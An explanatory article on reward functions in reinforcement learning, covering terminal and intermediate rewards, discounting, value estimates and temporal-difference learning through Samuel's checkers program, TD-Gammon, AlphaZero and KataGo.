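# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: intermediate rewards in chess and Go, and how rewards differ from human goals

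## How reinforcement learning states a goal as a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical quantity, the reward. The program receives a number after it acts, without being shown the right action, and a learning rule adjusts its later choices to increase the total. Researchers have used this method to teach robots to walk and to train the programs that overtook the best human Go players. One of these programs, AlphaGo, beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to describe chess and Go programs of every kind, including those that only plan ahead and those that learn.

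Chess and Go pose a particular problem for this method because only the result matters, and it comes at the end of the game. A program that starts with no knowledge may make forty moves or more before it gets a nonzero reward. Something has to guide it until then. People often call this guidance "intermediate reward", a phrase that covers several different things.

### The parts of the problem

When a learning program plays chess, the program is the *agent*. Everything it cannot change at will is the *environment*, including the board, the rules and the opponent, whose replies it can influence only through its own moves. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, define this boundary by what the agent controls, not by what it knows, so the rules of chess belong to the environment even if the program knows them perfectly. The reward also belongs to the environment,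 even when the same computer calculates it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it freely would have no task left.

At each turn the program faces a *state*, roughly the position on the board, and picks an *action*, which in chess is a legal move. The opponent replies. The program then has a new state in front of it and a *reward*, always a single number. One step therefore covers a white move and the black reply, and the game unrolls as a sequence:

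S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first move, A₀. If White's move ends the game, the final reward comes immediately, without a reply from Black. If Black's reply is checkmate, White's last move receives the reward for a loss.

A complete game is an *episode*, and every episode starts from the initial position. The program chooses moves using a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to each legal move a in state s. Learning means changing the policy based on experience.

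### The Markov decision process

Mathematicians call the whole arrangement a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a set of possible rewards, and a rule for what happens next:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r

For any given state and action, these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states and rewards. The rules of chess involve no chance, so the uncertainty comes from the opponent. Suppose White opens by advancing the king's pawn, and the opponent answers with the king's pawn in six games out of ten and the queen's bishop's pawn in the other four. Then p is 0.6 for the first resulting position and 0.4 for the second, each with a reward of 0. For the mating move at the end of the example game, p is 1 for the finished game with a reward of +1.

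A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a chessboard is not a Markov state, because it does not show whether the king has moved, which would rule out castling, or how often the position has occurred, which can make the game a draw. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, therefore takes in more than the placement of the pieces. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list among its inputs for chess the castling rights, a repetition count, a count of moves without progress, and a history of the last eight positions.

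### The standard rewards for chess and Go

A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation, action and result. Sutton and Barto give the usual one for chess: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every unfinished position. This is a *terminal reward* because every reward before the end of the game is zero. They advise that the reward should state what the designer wants and leave out how to get it, so they would give no reward for captures, which a program might pile up while losing the game. The approach rests on what they call the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximizing expected total reward.

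The exact numbers used as rewards determine how much risk the program takes. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Football leagues give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. On that scale the same gamble is worth an average of 1.5 points, so a program that learned from it would choose the gamble over a certain draw. The chess tournament scale of 1, ½ and 0 produces the same preferences as +1, 0 and −1, because it only halves the numbers and shifts them, as long as the program gives late results full weight.

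Unlike chess, Go usually needs no reward for a draw. The player with the higher score wins, and White normally gets compensation for moving second that includes half a point, so the scores cannot be level. The usual reward is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, regardless of the margin, and 0 for every unfinished position.

### Self-play

The program also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, it plays against its current self or an earlier version. AlphaZero started with random settings and chose the moves for both sides, playing 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go during training.

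At the end of each game the two sides get opposite rewards. In the example game, the program receives +1 as White and −1 as Black. These rewards do not cancel out, because the program learns from each position using the point of view of the player to move. White faced 40 positions in that game and Black 39, so the game supplies 40 examples of positions that led to a win and 39 that led to a loss.

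In self-play, Black is part of White's environment, and Black improves whenever the program does. The probabilities p therefore change during training. A trap that worked against last week's opponent may fail against this week's, so the program has to keep revising what it has learned. But the opponent is always about as strong as the program, which helps the program learn. A beginner that played only grandmasters would receive −1 after every game, whatever moves it made, and could not tell its better moves from its worse ones.

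### Return and discounting

The program's task is to maximize its expected *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. For the example game, the return at the start is:

G₀ = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₄₀ = 0 + 0 + … + 1 = 1

The return is "expected" because the opponent's replies vary, so the same policy brings different returns in different games. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given position.

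A designer may choose to count later rewards for less. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies each reward once for every reward that came before it:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ³⁹R₄₀

The first reward counts in full and the 40th carries a factor of γ³⁹. With γ = 0.99, the win is worth 0.99³⁹ at the start of the game, or about 0.68. After twenty moves it is worth 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and just before the mating move it is worth 1. Without a discount it is worth 1 at all three moments. (Authors number the rewards differently, some from zero and some from one, so exponents in the literature can differ by one.)

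Murphy (2025) explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that a discount of 0.99 amounts to assuming a 1% chance at every step that the interaction will end. On that reading, 0.68 is the chance that the game lasts long enough for the win to count.

Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks without an end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, but with γ = 0.99 it adds up to 100. Discounting also favours reaching a goal sooner. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount, and it shows no improvement however long it trains. An escape that takes an hour earns the same return as one that takes a minute, so the designer has given the robot no incentive to escape quickly. Similarly, without a discount, a chess program in a won position has no reason to prefer mate in three to mate in thirty.

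A discount would fix this, but it could also lead the program to risk games it was certain to win. Suppose the program can choose between a certain win on its 80th move and a risky attack that ends the game on its 40th, winning with probability 0.85 and losing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the certain win is worth 0.99⁷⁹, about 0.45. The attack is worth (0.85 − 0.15) × 0.99³⁹, about 0.47, so the program should attack, and it will lose three in twenty games that it could have won. Few chess players would make that choice. AlphaZero learned from the undiscounted result, so a win counted the same on whatever move it came.

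### Sparse rewards and their two difficulties

The rewards in the example game are 39 zeros and a one. A reward that is zero at almost every step is called *sparse*. A *dense* reward gives information at most steps. For example, a walking robot may get a reward at each step in proportion to how far it has just moved forward. A designer can often state the same goal either way. In Murphy's example, the program has to reach a target state. It may get 1 on reaching the target and nothing before, or it may get a number at every step that measures how closely the current state resembles the target.

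How dense a reward is depends on how much information it gives, though, not on how often it differs from zero. In another common design for the maze, the robot gets −1 for every step until it escapes. These rewards are all nonzero, but because they are identical, none of them shows whether the last turn was a good one.

Sparse rewards make learning hard for two reasons. One is *exploration*, because the program has to reach a reward before it can learn from it. A robot that wanders at random through a large maze may never find the exit. Self-play removes much of this difficulty in Go. Even when both players place stones at random, one of them finishes ahead, so from the first game one side gets +1 and the other gets −1.

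Random play earns a reward less often in chess, because a player has to know something to give checkmate. Labelle, in *Statistics on random chess games*, simulated 29.28 billion games in which both sides chose their legal moves at random. Checkmate ended 15.46% of them. In 66.0%, the players captured pieces until neither had enough left to give mate. Another 12.0% ended under the rule that stops a game after 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and 6.5% ended in stalemate, where the side to move is not in check but has no legal move. In *One billion random games*, the forum contributor sje reported a smaller run under slightly different drawing rules, with 15.3% checkmates and a mean length of 334 moves, evidently counting each side's moves separately. Roughly 85 in 100 games between such players therefore end with a reward of 0 for both.

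The treatment of very long games adds to the difference between chess and Go. In both games, Silver and colleagues stopped any game that exceeded a maximum length. They scored the Go games as they stood, which produced a winner, and recorded the chess games as draws.

These figures describe purely random players. Even at the start of training, AlphaZero was not quite as weak, because it looked ahead before each move with perfect knowledge of the rules and could find some mates that a random player would miss. It also played so many games that 15% of them was still a large number. The shortage of decisive games at the start is a handicap in chess, but enough computing power can overcome it. With 5,000 specialized processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training.

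Even in Go, self-play does not fully solve the problem of exploration. Two copies of one program share the same blind spots, and if neither tries a certain move, no result will show that the move is good. Designers therefore add some randomness to how the program chooses moves. The simplest method is to play a random action a small, fixed fraction of the time. AlphaZero added random noise to the probabilities it assigned to moves at the start of each search, and the amount of noise depended on how many legal moves the game usually offers.

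The other difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which moves led to the result. In the example game, without a discount, the return from each of White's 40 positions is 1. If White blundered on move 12 and Black failed to notice, the blunder gets the same +1 as the fine sacrifice on move 31. Telling them apart takes many games, over which the blunder's average return will fall because it leads to more losses than wins.

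Comparing moves by their average returns takes many games. Suppose one move wins 55% of games from a certain position and another wins 50%, with no draws. Each win returns +1 and each loss −1, so the average returns are 0.10 and 0. The program would have to play about 800 games with each move to distinguish that difference from chance. Those games would compare only two moves in one position, and most positions never come up twice. Self-play does not solve this problem in chess or Go, so the program needs a way to apply what it learns in one position to similar ones.

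### Three meanings of "intermediate reward"

Strictly speaking, an *intermediate reward* is a reward that the environment gives before the end of the episode, such as 0.1 for taking a knight, and that counts toward the return. A program that receives intermediate rewards therefore has a different task from one that is rewarded only for the result. If the intermediate rewards are badly chosen, further play will not correct the problem, because collecting them still increases the return.

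People also use the phrase for the program's own estimate of its prospects. Suppose that Black blunders in the example game and White's estimate of the final result jumps from 0.1 to 0.6. White has received no reward, and its return has not changed. Only the forecast has changed, and it can be wrong. If positions of that kind turn out to be lost more often than won, later results will lower the estimate. Chess programs used such numbers long before they learned them from experience. Plaat describes the classic design as an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is, combined with a search through possible moves. In 2016, Stockfish computed this score from features that human experts had devised, such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

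The third meaning is an extra prediction task that a designer adds to training. NeuroChess, a program of the 1990s, learned to predict both the final result of the game and certain features of the position two moves later. The second prediction gives the network something to learn from every couple of moves, before the game ends. It adds no reward and, like the estimate, is not part of the return. NeuroChess is weak evidence for the idea, since it won only 13% of its games against the program GnuChess.

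A number that a program receives partway through a task is an intermediate reward if it goes into the sum that the program maximizes. This includes the exploration bonus, a small reward that some designers add when a program tries something it has rarely tried before, even though the program's own code computes it. An on-screen score showing White two pawns ahead is usually not an intermediate reward, because it usually isn't part of that sum.

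The best-known chess and Go programs rely mainly on estimates of their chances of winning. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game. It guided its search from move to move with a forecast of that result, which it had learned from games against itself.

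## Value estimates as guidance during the game

The value of a state s under a policy π, which a value function estimates, is the expected return when the program starts in s and chooses its moves with π from then on:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

If the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, a position's value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If the program wins 50% of its games from a position, draws 30% and loses 20%, the position is worth 0.3. The value depends on the policy, so a sharp attacking position might be worth 0.6 to a strong player and −0.2 to a weak one who cannot find the moves that make the attack work.

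### The Bellman equation

The return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the state that follows:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Taking the expected value of both sides gives

v(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s]

Because the states are Markov, the expected return from the next state s′ depends only on s′ and on the policy, so it equals v(s′). Averaging over the program's possible moves and the opponent's possible replies then produces the *Bellman equation*:

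v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

The second sum runs over all next states and rewards, so a position is worth the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next position. The +1 for a win is the reward for the move that ends the game. The finished game has a value of 0 because no rewards remain.

Suppose White has two moves. It plays a quiet move 75% of the time, and Black's two equally likely replies lead to positions worth 0.6 and 0.2. The other 25% of the time it gives checkmate. Without a discount, the position is worth

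0.75 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) + 0.25 × (1 + 0) = 0.55

If the program always played the checkmating move here, this value would rise to 1. The values for the best possible policy follow a similar equation, which takes the maximum over the program's moves instead of the average.

A game with n positions gives n equations in n unknowns, the values of the positions, which a computer could in principle solve. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, according to Sutton and Barto, and chess has far more, so programs for such games have to estimate the values instead.

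### How a reward differs from a value

A value estimate is a prediction of success, as defined by the reward. The program can correct a wrong estimate by playing more games, but it cannot learn from them that +1 is the wrong reward for a win, because it measures everything else against the reward.

Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of rewards. But a program relies mostly on values to choose a move. Almost every legal move in chess brings an immediate reward of 0, so the program cannot rank moves by immediate reward alone.

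### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* moves each estimate toward the one that follows it. Let V(s) be the program's current estimate of the true value v(s). After each step the program calculates an error:

δ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

It then adds a fraction α of the error, called the step size, to the earlier estimate:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδ

Suppose the program is playing White and values its position at 0.2. It moves, Black replies, and the program values the new position at 0.5. With no reward in between and no discount, the error is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the first estimate becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23.

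The program moves its estimate only part of the way to 0.5, because Black may have replied badly. If Black finds a better reply next time, leading to a position worth 0.1, the error is −0.13 and the estimate falls to 0.217. Over many visits to the position, the estimate settles near the average value of the positions that follow, as the Bellman equation requires.

Sutton and Barto demonstrate the method with tic-tac-toe. The program keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position. It initially enters 1 for a completed row of its own, 0 for a loss or a draw, and 0.5 for every unfinished position. It usually makes the move with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another at random. It doesn't update the table after a random move, because the move might be a blunder it would normally avoid. If the opponent's play never changes and the step size shrinks suitably, the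 table converges to the true chances of winning under the program's best play.

### How a win spreads backwards

Consider a game that always passes through five positions, A to E, and then ends in a win with a reward of 1. All five estimates start at 0, and the step size is 0.5 to keep the example short. After each game the estimates are:

| Game | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
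| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In the first game, only E's estimate changes, because the other four positions each lead to a position with an estimate of 0. In the second game, D's estimate moves halfway toward E's estimate of 0.50 from the first game. The win doesn't affect A's estimate until the fifth game.

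A program that learns from the final result alone would move all five estimates toward 1 after the game. With the same step size, they would all reach 0.50 after one game and 0.97 after five. In this example, it would learn faster than the temporal-difference program because the game involves no luck and every result is the same.

Results usually vary, so the estimated value of a later position can be better evidence than the result of a single game. Suppose the program has reached position D in 100 games, winning 50 and losing 50, and values it at 0. It then reaches a new position, X, that always leads to D, and it happens to win that game. Learning from the result moves the estimate for X toward 1, based on one game. Temporal-difference learning moves it toward D's value of 0, which is based on 100 games and is closer to X's true value.

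A method called TD(λ) combines the two. When the program finds an error in its latest estimate, it also corrects its estimates for earlier positions in the game, reducing the correction by a factor of λ (lambda) for each step back. It corrects only the latest estimate if λ = 0, and applies the full correction all the way back to the start of the game if λ = 1. In the five-position game, with λ = 0.5, the first win would raise E by 0.50, D by 0.25, C by 0.13, B by 0.06 and A by 0.03.

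### Evaluation functions in classical chess programs

Plaat traces the classic combination of search and a hand-written evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. This combination was still the basis of Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A simple evaluation function adds up the material, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. It then adjusts for features such as king safety. If White has a queen against a rook and a knight, the material score is 9 − 8 = +1. A programmer might subtract 1.5 because White's king is exposed, which lowers the score to −0.5, a slight disadvantage for White.

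These scores are rough value estimates on a different scale. A higher score should mean a better chance of winning, though a score of +3 isn't a probability or an expected return. The program can still use the scores to choose between moves, because that only requires the order of the scores.

The search makes up for some of the crudeness. In the *minimax* method, the program scores the positions at the end of its look-ahead and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score at its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A program playing White that looks only at its own move scores the capture at +1. If it also considers Black's reply, which takes the queen, the score falls to −8, so it plays a different move.

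Counting a captured rook as 5 in the evaluation has a different effect from giving the program a reward of 5 for capturing it. The search uses the count to compare possible futures and then discards it. Programmers score checkmate above any amount of material, so a program that sees a forced mate will sacrifice its queen for it. If the program instead received a reward of 5 for capturing a rook, 1 for winning and −1 for losing, it would get a higher return from taking the rook and then losing (5 − 1 = 4) than from giving mate at once (1).

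A material count can still lead a searching program astray, for example by making it take a pawn when the opponent has a mating attack just beyond its look-ahead. A deeper search would correct that mistake. It would not help a program that is paid for captures, because the extra depth would only let it find more captures. (A designer can also turn an estimate into a carefully constructed extra reward that leaves the best play unchanged.)

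Hand-written evaluation worked less well in Go, where all the stones are alike and have no fixed values to add up. Plaat writes that Go programs improved strongly from 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates positions by sampling possible continuations.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a program playing checkers in 1952 and one that learned in 1955. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his experiments. Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would take 10²¹ centuries, even on a machine that examined three billion moves a second.

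Samuel's checkers program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. It looked further if a capture was pending, because a piece count in the middle of an exchange is misleading. Samuel regarded the features with small weights as intermediate goals. If the program found no win, it looked for a gain in pieces, and if it found none, it looked for a better position.

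The program learned by comparing the score it had saved for the position at one turn with a new score, calculated by looking ahead from its next turn. If the new score was higher, the saved score had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. This is essentially temporal-difference learning. The program had 38 features to choose from and used 16 at a time, dropping those that proved uninformative.

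The program could not change the weight on piece advantage, a term that counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel considered this term necessary to define the task. He explained that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

The learning rule contained no explicit reward for winning. Sutton and Barto conclude that the program's goal was in effect to improve its piece advantage, which in checkers is closely correlated with winning. Game results helped determine which weights the program kept, but did not supply the target for individual scores. In self-play, a version called Alpha changed its weights after each move, while its opponent, Beta, kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was stopped, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha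 lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero.

This meant the program could give every position the same score and still satisfy its rule that successive scores agree. A reward for the result would have prevented this. In the five-position game above, all the estimates would stay at 0 without the final reward of 1. Every error would be zero, even though the estimates would contain no information about how to win.

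Samuel knew of this danger. He noted that the program might come to rely on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but he thought the fixed weight on piece advantage prevented this. Sutton and Barto argue that the fixed weight only makes the failure less likely, because the program could still adjust its other weights to cancel its effect. For example, if another feature rose and fell with the number of pieces, a large negative weight on that feature could offset the piece advantage.

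Samuel's checkers program separately tested whether one side was unable to move, which loses the game. It also responded more strongly to changes in score that indicated an almost certain win or loss. These measures gave the scores some connection to the result, but mainly when the search could reach the end of the game.

Sutton and Barto report that Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long self-play, and that it improved again after its largest weight was set to zero. Samuel believed the program was stuck with a set of weights that no small change could improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that its scores may instead have become consistent with each other but no longer related to winning.

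It still learned to play reasonably well. In the first test series, it played extremely poorly for seven games, but after 21 games some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". In a second series, with a more stable learning procedure, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, drew six and lost four. This score is little evidence of its absolute strength, since Beta was an earlier version of the same program. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a double corner. The piece advantage stays the same throughout such an ending, so it can't be used to tell which moves make progress.

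Samuel had solved a similar problem in a simpler program that stored positions and their scores. When every move led to a winning position, the scores did not favor the direct route. He reduced each score slightly for every move between it and the position being evaluated. The program then favored quick wins and slow losses, much as it would with a discount.

His work received so much attention that many people thought checkers was solved. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, researchers then largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. But *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's 1967 paper, describes a much stronger program that still could not outplay the masters.

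### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program whose neural network learned by playing against itself to estimate the result of the game from a given position. In backgammon, players roll dice to race their pieces around and off the board. A normal win earns one point, a win before the opponent has removed any pieces earns two, and the players can agree to raise the stakes during the game.

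The first version of the network had 198 inputs. For each point on the board, four inputs described White's pieces and four described Black's, for a total of 192. The other six recorded the pieces that had been hit, the pieces that had left the board, and whose turn it was. The inputs fed into 40 hidden units, each of which calculated a weighted sum and converted it to a number between 0 and 1. The outputs estimated each side's chances of a normal or double win.

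At each turn, the program scored every legal way to play the dice roll, about 20 on average, and chose the best. It then changed the network's weights with TD(λ):

change in weights = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the network's estimate at step t. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the estimate for an earlier position k. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced Yₜ₊₁. This substitution tied all the estimates to winning and losing, which Samuel's learning rule had not done.

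The network also dealt with the problem that most positions never occur twice. It used the same weights to evaluate every position, so correcting one estimate also changed the estimates for similar positions.

The weights started at random, so the first games were very poor and often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, by Tesauro's count, it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 computer championship. (Sutton and Barto give the number as 300,000.)

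Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the inputs, such as the strength of a blockade. Later versions also looked further ahead when choosing moves. Sutton and Barto list these results against leading human players:

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Various grandmasters | −7 points in 38 games |
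| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 points in 20 games |

These matches are short for a game with so much luck, but expert analysis supports the same conclusion. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played certain opening rolls. For 30 years, they had left a piece exposed in the hope of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the back pieces more highly, and after some tournament successes nearly all experts switched.

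TD-Gammon needed hand-designed features to reach master level. With only the raw board as input, the network became a strong intermediate player. The features described the position but added no reward, and the program learned from experience how much each one mattered.

### Where value estimates go wrong

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although a choice between good moves can depend on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that the errors largely cancelled out because the positions a program compares in one turn are very similar, so the network tends to overrate or underrate them all by about the same amount. If two moves are worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network rates them at 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the better one. The errors are less likely to cancel when the moves lead to very different positions.

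Estimates are also less reliable for positions that the program has seldom seen. The program steers toward positions it overrates, so results tend to correct those estimates, but it avoids positions it underrates, so those errors can persist. The dice in backgammon reduce this problem by forcing the program into varied positions. Tesauro warns that in a game without chance, a program that plays only against itself may explore a small range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works well within that range. Values can also change more abruptly in chess than in backgammon, because every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and a small change on the board can turn one into another.

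Another weakness of temporal-difference learning is that errors can spread, because it trains estimates on other estimates. If the program wrongly values position D at 0.9, it will raise its estimate for C, which leads to D, and then for B, which leads to C. After game results correct the estimate for D, the correction has to spread back through C and B.

In a network, the targets also move, because changing the weights to fix one estimate changes the others. Samuel ran into a version of this problem when his program compared a score calculated with its old weights to one calculated with its new weights, and the weights began to oscillate. He stopped this by recalculating the old score after every change. The proof that the tic-tac-toe table converges does not apply to TD-Gammon, which used a network instead of a table and played an opponent that kept changing. A program can avoid training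 on its own estimates by using only final results, as AlphaZero's value network did, but each result is a noisier measure of how good the earlier positions were.

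## Programs rewarded only for the result: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

For the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of expert players, then improved it through self-play, rewarding it only for the result of each game. DeepMind trained another network to predict the winner from a given position. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

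Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero estimated its probability of winning, which is enough for Go, while AlphaZero estimated the expected result and so allowed for draws. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best version, which it replaced only when a new version won 55% of test games against it. AlphaZero kept a single network and updated it continually. Neither program received any reward before the end of the game.

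### AlphaZero's tree search

For each position s, AlphaZero's neural network calculates two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, which start at random.

The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. It chooses better by looking ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising continuations more often than poor ones. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the positions that the search has already explored. At each position it takes the move a with the highest score:

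Q(s, a) + k · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. N(s) is the number of simulations that have continued past position s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that chose move a. The constant k sets the weight of exploration. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and few simulations have chosen it.

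When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, v, and the program includes v in the average for every move on the way there. It reverses the sign for the opponent's moves, since a position worth 0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of v.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations. With k = 1, the scores might be:

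| Move | p | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The next simulation tries C again because its one visit led to a good position, even though the network gave it a probability of only 0.1. If the averages stayed the same, 800 simulations would visit A about 82 times, B 23 times and C 695 times, so the program would strongly favor C.

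### The training loop

AlphaZero divides each move's visit count by the total to get a new list of probabilities, π. In the example, π is about 0.10 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.87 for C. In training, AlphaZero picks moves for both sides at random with these probabilities until the game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1. It stores every position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.

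The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of the network's error:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one. When the network gives v = 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player wins and 1.44 if the player loses. For positions that lead to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40% of the time, the average error is smallest at v = 0.2, the expected result.

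The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. For each move, the logarithm of the network's probability is multiplied by the move's share of the search visits, and the term is the sum of these products with the sign reversed. It is 2.09 in the example and would fall to its minimum of 0.46 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. Training on this term lets the network produce, without searching, move probabilities that previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better probabilities.

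The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing its training games.

None of these terms is a reward. The learning rule uses the loss to change the network, but the program does not choose its moves to reduce the loss. The result z does not appear in the term that trains the move probabilities. If White blunders and still wins, the second term pushes the network's move probabilities toward those the search produced for that position, regardless of the win. The result affects the move probabilities only indirectly, by training v, which guides later searches.

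*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs in which the program could resign in 80% of the games once its expected score fell to 5% or less. When it resigned, the result depended partly on its own estimate of the score. It played the other 20% to the end, which could reveal positions that it would have resigned but could have saved.

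### From one late result to guidance at every move

Before its first training games, AlphaZero's estimates are useless, and only simulations that reach the end of a game give reliable information. Simulations are most likely to do so from positions near the end, so the network can learn first which of those positions win. A search from a slightly earlier position can then reach positions that the network evaluates accurately, which lets the search distinguish between moves even though the program receives no reward at the earlier position.

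The search also makes the program less sensitive to errors in v. In minimax, a single badly overrated position can determine the choice of move, because it passes the best score up the tree. AlphaZero averages the scores, so if the network overrates one position in a hundred by 1 and evaluates the rest correctly, the average is off by only 0.01. Silver and colleagues suggest that this averaging may be why the search works well with a neural network, which can make odd errors.

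A game of 80 positions supplies 80 lists of move probabilities π, each available as soon as the search for that move finishes, but only one result. Wu (2020) argues in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that results are therefore the scarcer training data. Shorter searches would let the program play more games and collect more results, but would also produce worse move probabilities.

At the start of its main training run, Wu's Go program KataGo searched up to 600 positions on a random quarter of its moves and only 100 on the others, and it learned only from the longer searches. In shorter experiments, a version that always used searches of the same length took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

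### AlphaZero's results

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, with one minute for each move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | AlphaZero's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours |

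AlphaZero had 28 wins at chess, 25 with White and three with Black. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Its training times were short because it used thousands of specialized processors at once. Its Go opponent was an early version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind eventually trained for much longer.

The chess match conditions are open to criticism. Silver and colleagues set Stockfish to its highest skill level and describe the settings as tournament conditions. But they ran it on 64 processor threads with only one gigabyte of memory to store earlier search results. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, or about 4.2 billion in a minute. Even at one byte each, the memory could have held only about a quarter of them, although many would have been repeats. The fixed limit of one minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time on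 easy moves to spend on hard ones. AlphaZero ran on four processors designed for neural networks, so there was no simple way to give both programs equal hardware.

These objections make the size of AlphaZero's advantage uncertain. They matter less to the question of rewards, because even a draw with Stockfish would have shown that a program could reach its level without rewards for material or position.

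Other chess programs had already learned through self-play to evaluate positions. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, which started with random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Meep's programmers chose the features it evaluated, whereas AlphaZero's network started from the placement of the pieces and the rules.

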